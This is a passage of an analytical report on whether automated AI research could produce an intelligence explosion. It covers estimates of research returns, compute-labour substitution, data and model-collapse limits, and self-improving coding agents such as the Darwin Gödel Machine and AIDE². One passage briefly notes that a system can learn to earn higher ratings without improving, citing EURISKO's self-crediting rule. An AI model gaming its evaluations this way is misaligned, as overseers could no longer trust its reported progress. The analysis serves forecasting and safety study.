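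Davidson and Houlden try to correct for such problems one at a time. They start with an r of 1.4 for training efficiency in vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the first stage of training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to find new methods for. They also expect returns to worsen by 2030, which brings r to 1.2. They get their range by dividing and multiplying this by three. They estimate a chance of about 60% that progress would speed up after full automation, at least at first, and this follows almost directly from the range they chose.

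Even a well-measured r would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculates that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. But a λ above 1 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, as if they never duplicated one another's work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

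### A simulation with six inputs

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurs only if the efficiency return and the capability return are both above 1. He calculates the two returns from six inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff, per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
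| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| How quickly work thins out in longer tasks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency return is the 1.07 calculated above. For the capability return, he divides the growth of the ceiling set by human-only tasks by the growth of research staff:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

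The product in the numerator is the rate at which software progress shrinks the share of research that only people can do. Dividing it by 1 − σ gives the growth rate of the ceiling.

Tadepalli then drew random values for all six inputs from their ranges 200,000 times and calculated both returns for each draw. The efficiency return had a median of 1.07 and was above 1 in 56% of draws. The capability return was above 1 in 85% of draws. Its median of 2.01 was lower than the baseline estimate because the baseline values of σ and k are both towards the high end of their ranges.

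| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, in a model that may be wrong, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

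The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value alone would on average remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

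This ranking depends on how wide he made each range. The highest value for efficiency growth is almost five times the lowest, compared with less than twice for staff growth, so efficiency was likely to matter more. The range for staff growth also leaves out the much slower growth of the sector as a whole. If he had included it, uncertainty about how to count researchers would have mattered more.

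The baseline for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates. The first, 1.17 a year, is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting hardware improvements. Tadepalli gives it half the weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI. The other half is split evenly between training efficiency in language models (0.99), training efficiency in vision (0.92) and an estimate that counts only gains available at any scale of training (0.09). The price data alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36, so the result is close to the threshold partly because of his weighting.

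### From time horizons to automated work

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

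To find out how work is spread across short and long tasks, he uses 96 tasks from METR's test suite that people completed while METR timed them. About 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. Above that point he fits a Pareto curve, which means that the share of work still out of reach falls by the same percentage with every doubling of the horizon. For a horizon of h hours, the share left to people is roughly

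0.74 × (h/4)^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Since 2023, time horizons on METR's task suite have doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. Only the software part counts toward an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

We can compare the curve with figures Anthropic has reported. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2.3 hours. If horizons doubled every 131 days, the leading models would have reached about 16 hours a year later. The curve implies that models with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of AI research. At 27 hours, the longest horizon METR had reported for a public model by November 2026, it implies 94%. But in August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI did only 26% of Anthropic's research and development with no more than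 high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

Part of this gap is a difference in definition, because a company may closely supervise work that AI could do alone. It also takes time to reorganise a research team around a new model. The level matters less than the rate, since Tadepalli's condition depends only on how quickly the human share shrinks, but the rates don't match well either. At Anthropic, the share of work that needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of about 0.7 a year, while the curve implies 2.5. With Anthropic's rate in the formula, the capability return drops from 3.45 to about 0.95.

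Two figures from one company suggest that the capability condition has less margin than his baseline implies, and that the conversion from horizons to automated work could be off by a factor of three or four. They can't replace his estimate, especially as automation at the company may have been speeding up.

The curve has other weaknesses. Only 15 of the timed tasks took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so its predictions for today's horizons go beyond the data. Starting Tadepalli's fit at one hour instead of four lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. METR also chose tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, which are unlikely to be representative of AI research. Real models also have no sharp cut-off in the length of task they can complete, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its horizon showed.

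### Whether researchers can replace chips

Tadepalli's simulation ignores experiment compute, and Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how much of it researchers can do without. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute and fewer people if wages rise relative to the price of compute. The more easily one can replace the other, the further it will shift. With K for research compute, H for the number of staff, w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the relationship is

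ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

The slope of this line is the estimate of σ, 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute therefore went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. At that value, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not by itself stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ on the assumption that researchers can learn only from experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments the company has enough compute to run, so they divided research compute by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra AI labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

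The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. Compute use per researcher has risen by the square of the fall in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also become a hundred times as big. An experiment of that size uses a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to a researcher. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the tenfold rise in their relative price, so σ is 0.

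The two versions therefore give different explanations for why companies bought more compute. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, companies were taking advantage of cheap chips. If researchers need large experiments, companies had to spend more and more to keep up. Price and spending data can't settle which explanation is right, because that depends on how well results from small training runs carry over to large ones.

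The second version also relies on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used far more compute than the final training run. A different ratio would not distort the estimate if it had stayed the same throughout, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

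Other inputs also involved guesswork. The staff counts include people who do no research, and for many of the years the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone, and with local wages to isolate pay changes unrelated to the company's own research. Most versions gave similar results, with σ between about 1.5 and 2.8 under the first assumption and near or below zero under the second. But when they calculated compute prices differently, σ under the first assumption fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research.

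### When everything grows at once

The estimates of r have a related problem, because they come from years in which companies added both chips and researchers. Some methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from larger machines. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make the estimates higher than r would be with a fixed stock of chips.

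Ho and Whitfill calculated how large the correction could be. They estimated that compute makes up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If σ is 1 and the number of chips is fixed, a 1% increase in labour then increases research by only about a third of 1%, so r must be divided by three. Their central estimate of r falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. Only the very top of the range for language models stays above 1.

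Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r by a quarter. They argue that companies could not run more of the large experiments that matter most, even as their compute grew. But at its median setting, their own model gives labour only half the weight in research, which would justify cutting r by at least half if compute had grown as fast as labour. With that cut, their series of adjustments would end at about 0.8 instead of 1.2. Their argument about large experiments also makes so small a correction harder to defend, because Whitfill and Wu find that labour can't replace compute at all under the same assumption.

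The true value of r might also be higher. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later stages and better tools, which have contributed a lot to recent progress. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which undervalues gains in capability if Tadepalli's objection to the growth equation is right.

When research effort and productivity rise together, it is hard to tell whether the effort had any effect. Erdil and colleagues show this with US productivity and research spending from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The growth rates still give a usable ratio, but only if we assume that research drove productivity. The data can't rule out that λ is zero and that productivity would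 have grown just as fast with no increase in research. Erdil and colleagues could reject this possibility for Stockfish, whose testing effort rose and fell more independently. But its developers may have put in more effort when the program was improving quickly, in which case progress also caused research.

Tadepalli's ratio has a further weakness: its two growth rates come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, and the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The training estimates for language models and vision go back to 2012, when AI companies were small and academics did much more of the work. The model's interpretation of the ratio is valid only if both rates cover the same years. An AI company could use its own records to produce a matched quarterly series of staff, experiment compute and efficiency, but no company has published one.

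### Experiments in place of historical data

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from historical data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose three kinds of experiment.

An experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Historically, both improved together, but in an experiment researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data by itself.

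Another experiment would give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. This would avoid the problem of cause and effect that Erdil and colleagues could not solve for chess, since a random budget can't depend on how promising the research looks. It would also measure directly how much a shortage of compute slows researchers down. Whitfill and Wu plan trials of this kind to estimate σ. A company could also vary labour, by giving teams different numbers of AI agents. That would test a much wider range of labour than ordinary hiring does, which matters because an explosion would involve increases in labour far beyond those in the historical data.

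The third kind would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ on this point, so this kind may be the most valuable of the three. It is also the most expensive, because checking a method at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Smaller tests could still show whether predictions hold over, say, a hundredfold increase in compute, and whether they become less accurate as the increase grows.

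## Experiments on where algorithmic gains come from and what data they need

A self-improvement loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips depends on new ideas. Estimates of r assume that researchers will keep finding ideas much as they did in the past, but a steady rate of efficiency progress doesn't show what they found. It may have been a stream of new algorithms, one good design whose advantage grew as training runs got bigger, or better data. If the number of chips stopped growing, some of these sources of progress would slow much more than others. Experiments that retrain old and new models under the same conditions can partly separate them.

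### Taking a modern model apart

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for the first stage of training a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the innovations behind that number. They trained small versions of a modern transformer, removed or replaced one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

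Most of the innovations made little difference. A few, such as the Adam optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights during training, roughly halved the compute needed, and none cut it by more than three-quarters. Together, the innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other studies suggested that the untested ones would add less than another tenfold. The gains also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the changes separating the 2017 transformer from a modern one would have given a 3.5-fold gain if their individual gains had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.3-fold.

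Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs in training runs of different sizes. Before transformers, many language models used a design called an LSTM (long short-term memory network). In runs of about 10^15 arithmetic operations, an LSTM needed six times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss, and in runs thirty times larger it needed 26 times as much. The fitted curves imply that every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

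The other change that mattered more at scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Until 2022, they followed advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models, when they should have increased model size and training data in equal proportion. Following that advice did almost no harm in runs of about 10^20 operations, but it would have wasted roughly nine tenths of the compute in the largest runs of recent years.

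In the version of their study presented at a 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold depends on scale. A November 2026 revision lowers these figures to 3,360-fold and 1,309-fold. In both versions, innovations that help equally at every scale account for only about 2.6-fold. This combines a roughly twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a 1.3-fold gain from later refinements to the transformer. The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two later studies in which their advantage grows with scale, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other in much larger runs.

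The totals are extrapolations, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations and the study extends their curve to about 10^23, a million times further. If the gap between the slopes of the two designs were a quarter smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. But in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the switch to transformers and the corrected balance of model size and data accounted for most of the gain.

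### Ideas that pay off only in large runs

An idea whose advantage grows with scale can look worthless in a small test. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the old one in a small run, but its relative efficiency grows with scale as fast as transformers' did compared with LSTMs. A researcher would sensibly drop it after the small run, even though it would be about a hundred times as efficient as the old one in a run a million times larger.

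Researchers also make the opposite error. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Comparing slopes across several small runs is better than relying on a single score, but extrapolation turns a small error in a slope into a very large one, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the bad advice about model size lasted until 2022 partly because it had done developers little harm until then, and partly because exposing it took many expensive training runs.

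Scale-dependent ideas also distort the measurement of progress. If a company switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then discovered nothing but kept buying chips, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, because the benefit of the switch grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with more compute each year, improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, the same models don't improve from year to year relative to ordinary transformers.

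With a fixed stock of chips, that kind of progress would mostly stop. Using the study's original figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, as compute actually grew, with a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. In the second case, efficiency doubles about every thirteen months instead of about every seven, and the transformer still supplies most of the gain. In a companion piece, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought notes that halving the rate of progress in this way would also halve r, which would put most published central estimates below 1.

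The same finding can support the opposite forecast. If each level of compute opens up its own pool of ideas, an explosion that began with far larger runs than today's might find many ideas that nobody has had the means to notice. Good ideas would also be easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer. By 2026, a good transformer would beat an LSTM a thousandfold, and even a badly built one might beat it a hundredfold, so no one could overlook it. This makes the number of chips at the start of an explosion important. But nobody can measure a pool of undiscovered ideas, whereas the lower historical rate is based on observation, though heavily extrapolated.

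### Better data counted as better algorithms

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. He guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and he doubts that their architectures differ enough to explain such a large gain.

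His main source, Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed at the skills that benchmarks test, but he offers no measurements and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". AI companies' spending does suggest that they think data matters. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, much of it from AI companies.

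Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model, shows how much good data can reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. However, that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and a model can't surpass its teacher by copying it. Ho adds that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (data that models generate) and still find very fast progress, which is a further problem for the data explanation. But he thinks better data explains more easily than scale why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

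Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the question directly by choosing one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on much more of the web and used a filter trained to predict which text would improve a model. Since loss can't be compared fairly across datasets, they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

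Newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying those gains gives 44-fold, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report for both changes together implies a gain of only about 15-fold. How much each change contributes therefore depends partly on which comes first, though data contributes more in either order. Starting from the 2019 data and recipe, switching to the new data gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only about 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then multiplies that by four.

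The runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the result may not hold at frontier scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text, and Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Newer training recipes also made very large runs stable enough to finish, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. Byrnes estimated a similar split for the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. He guessed that data contributed a factor of 8, learning algorithms 5, cheaper hardware 6 and hardware-specific optimisation 2.5, though he says he has never trained a language model.

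A loop with a fixed number of chips might gain more by improving its data than its architectures. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could train models on different datasets and see which worked best. Ho thinks better training tasks alone might sustain an explosion. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and a loop can't keep improving its selection from a fixed stock forever.

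### The supply of human text

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated in a 2024 update that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, and that only 10–40% of it was good enough to train on after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to about five times as much text. After adjusting for quality and repetition, the update put the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, a pace that would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

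That deadline matters more for companies that keep enlarging their models than for a loop with a fixed supply of chips. Datasets grew because training runs grew. If compute is fixed, the best dataset size stays about the same, and a more efficient algorithm may need less text to reach a given level of ability. Forethought therefore sees little risk that the loop will run short of data, and more risk that the data won't be good enough.

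So far, companies have improved training data largely by collecting what people already know. They filter the web for its best pages and pay experts to demonstrate their work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build example financial models. Once an AI surpasses the experts, it can no longer improve by learning from their demonstrations. It must then produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual, which takes compute.

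Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because it should slow every later step by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. In Jones's equation, this lowers δ and leaves r unchanged. The argument fails if better data becomes harder to make as the AI improves, since that would raise β and lower r. As its best evidence that the effect is small, Forethought points out that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, and progress may not have slowed there. But that evidence comes from data still below top-expert level, which people could check and correct.

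### Models trained on their own output

The obvious substitute for human text is model-written text. In the simplest version, researchers train a model on human data, train the next model on text the first one generates, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that this does lasting damage. As *Context Collapse* (2026) describes their result, rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. Further rounds can leave the model useless, an outcome known as model collapse.

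Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and a successor trained only on those sentences can't recover it. Larger datasets delay the losses without preventing them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple case, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the one before. The minimum damage depends on the number of generations squared, divided by the number of samples in each, so a hundred times as much data allows only ten times as many generations for the same minimum damage.

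In the same analysis, keeping even 1% human data in the training mix makes a qualitative difference. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise finds that adding synthetic data to the real data, rather than replacing it, reduces the damage. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that accumulating real and synthetic data keeps errors from growing without limit in a simple statistical model, but it also cites critics who think accumulation only delays collapse unless fresh human data arrives in every round. In another theoretical result, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger dataset.

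Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Context Collapse* describes collapse as a decline that ends in a useless model, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done on the same amount of natural data. A model could stay stable indefinitely and still count as collapsed under the second definition. A self-improvement loop needs each generation to be better than the last, so stability is not enough.

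Better training methods can postpone the decline. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports a method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are often typical of machine-written text. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Such methods slow the loop's loss of information but don't give it new information about the world.

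### Answers that a program can check

In these experiments, each model learns from everything its predecessor wrote, right or wrong. A loop can do much better if something outside the model separates good output from bad. In self-play, the rules of the game do this. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and used the result of each game to learn which play had worked. EURISKO's simulated fleet battles served the same purpose.

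Companies now train language models in a similar way, with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each answer with a known result or runs the model's code through tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can find solutions better than any in its original data. As the model improves, it starts to solve problems that were once too hard to learn from, which gives it new training material. Forethought expects this to work beyond human level because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

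Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though these models cost more to run. Patel and Han say that so much of the last two years' progress came from reinforcement learning that pretraining may no longer be the most important stage of training.

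Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 64 tries give it a 47% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, 64 tries will almost never produce a success to reinforce. Millidge argues that the method began to work partly because language models had learned enough from text to get some answers right. For similar reasons, Forethought suspects that the method's benefits grow with scale, but finds no experiment that settles the matter. If they do grow with scale, a self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from reinforcement learning than its recent results suggest.

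Checking outputs can also restore the gains from training on synthetic data. *SynthSentry* (2026), in a survey of earlier work, reports that models trained on synthetic data improve with scale again when a signal shows which outputs are right. It also notes that other researchers have found gains from self-improvement that later reversed or reached a limit. A checker therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop will last. The model can learn only what the checked problems cover, and a person or system has to keep supplying harder ones.

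Much of AI research has no quick check. Tests can show that the code for an experiment runs, but not that the experiment was worth running. A company can instead pay people to judge the work or have another model rate it. The ratings and their errors then become part of the loop, and a system may learn to earn higher ratings without getting any better, as EURISKO's self-crediting rule H59 showed.

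How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems. Forethought believed in September 2026 that this carryover was still fairly limited. If that doesn't change, companies may have to record researchers at work and build training tasks for most of the steps in AI research, which would delay when AI could run the loop alone.

The ultimate test of an AI research idea is whether it produces a better model. A company can run this test without outside data, but each test requires a training run, and a small run can give the wrong result for an idea that helps only at scale. Limited compute is therefore one reason good training signals are scarce.

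### Missing abilities

Several researchers think today's models lack something more basic than data for particular skills. Millidge sees the money spent on expert demonstrations as a sign that models lack the "core of learning" that a general intelligence would need. He compares this effort to the expert systems of the 1980s, into which programmers entered specialists' knowledge by hand, and doubts that covering every skill this way would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Patel (2025) similarly argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need the separate training tasks that companies build for using a web browser or Excel.

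The ability they mean is learning from few examples. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while the largest training sets had some 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Forethought thinks AI will probably still be worse at this when it first matches human researchers overall, and that this would hinder the loop. Models understand the transformer so well because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material exists, so the AI may be worse at working with its own invention than with the design it replaced. It could write the missing textbooks and examples itself, but that would take compute and time.

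It is unclear whether training has been getting better at using data. In an earlier analysis, Ho and colleagues attributed most efficiency progress in language models to learning more from the same data, but small changes to their statistical method sometimes reversed the result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the comparison with humans is unfair, because people can look for the information they need and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in its first stage of training mostly reads what others have written. On this view, reinforcement learning should narrow the gap, and the self-improvement loop doesn't need an undiscovered method.

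Patel also emphasises continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience on the job. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel says large companies have been slow to reorganise around AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because managers are too set in their ways. Mowshowitz expects uneven progress, with each task out of reach until the technology is ready and then done. Models can already learn a good deal from material in their context without any change to their weights, and Forethought notes that this takes far fewer examples than training does. A model that could retain such lessons permanently would also shorten the generation time, since it could benefit from the last experiment without waiting for the next training run.

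Forethought also names research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Written records contain a lot of finished code but much less about why researchers chose one experiment over another. More compute can partly make up for poor taste, because the best ideas among those whose benefits depend on scale stand out more clearly in larger runs. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have to recognise those ideas from weaker evidence.

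## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves or do AI research

Researchers have used language models to revive EURISKO's basic design, in which a program changes its own code, runs a test, keeps the change if the result is good enough, and repeats. Since 2025, they have run several such systems and published scores from before and after the changes, which Lenat never did. Others have given AI agents a training script or an open research question and let them work on it for days.

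### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then tries between 10 and 200 programming tasks, with the most promising versions getting the most. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its parent scored higher.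 Keeping weaker versions helped, because the line that led to the best agent got worse twice, in rounds 4 and 56, before it outscored all earlier agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a lot of expensive computing. The useful changes included giving itself a tool for viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

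Zhang and colleagues tested whether the self-improvement itself mattered by repeating the experiment with the original agent writing every change. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This comparison is good evidence that some of the improvements made the system better at improving itself, which nobody could establish for EURISKO.

The rise in the agent's score isn't evidence of accelerating growth. It averaged less than 0.4 percentage points a round, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as continuous but don't report that it sped up. They leave open whether a longer run would have raised the score further. A score capped at 100% is also a poor way to detect acceleration, because it has to level off eventually however good the agent becomes.

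### Its successors

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system from about the same time, in which an agent edits its own code and each gain in coding ability is meant to improve the next edit. Its score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Later systems changed parts of the search that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does, not only by its own performance. This suits a self-improvement loop better, since an agent may be good at fixing bugs and still produce poor successors. Hyperagents also make the procedure for proposing changes editable, which brought gains in several fields, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

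AIDE², built by the start-up Weco, comes closest to improving an AI researcher. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task by running experiments. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on held-out tests. Every version gets the same evaluation budget. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) that the system ran unattended for eight days and accepted seven successive improvements. The resulting agents matched or beat one that people had spent two years developing.

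The obvious next step would be to have the improved research agent run the outer loop and see whether it finds better rewrites than its predecessor did. 虎嗅网 points out that nobody has shown it would. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, Weco itself claims only the first of three levels of self-improvement. AIDE² therefore shows that an AI can improve an AI researcher several times in a row, but not how large the feedback is.

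### Why a fixed model sets a limit

Nearly all of these systems rewrite the scaffold around a language model but don't change the model itself. Zhang and colleagues also wanted their system to rewrite its own training script, but training a new model in each round would have taken too much computing.

A scaffold can improve a model's results by giving it better tools, splitting up a task or letting it try again. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and never solves another. With five attempts and a perfect way to pick the right answer, its chance of solving the first problem rises to 83%, but its chance of solving the second is still zero. Better tools may make some problems of the second kind solvable. Once changes to the scaffold have produced most of the gains they can, only a better model will help. The same model also has to propose those changes, so its limits affect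 the search for a better scaffold as well as performance on the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one used in the experiment. In the original scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19%, no better than the 20% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the scaffold evolved over 80 rounds of improvement, the newer model scored 59.5% and the older one 50%. The better model helped only after the scaffold had improved, because the original scaffold was too poor for a better model to make a difference.

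*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the field, reports results for SIA, a system that can change both its scaffold and its model's weights. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, SIA's score levelled off at 50% when it changed only the scaffold, and rose to 70% when it also trained the weights. To keep improving, a loop must therefore eventually train the model, and each round then takes as long as a training run.

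### AlphaEvolve and an estimate of k

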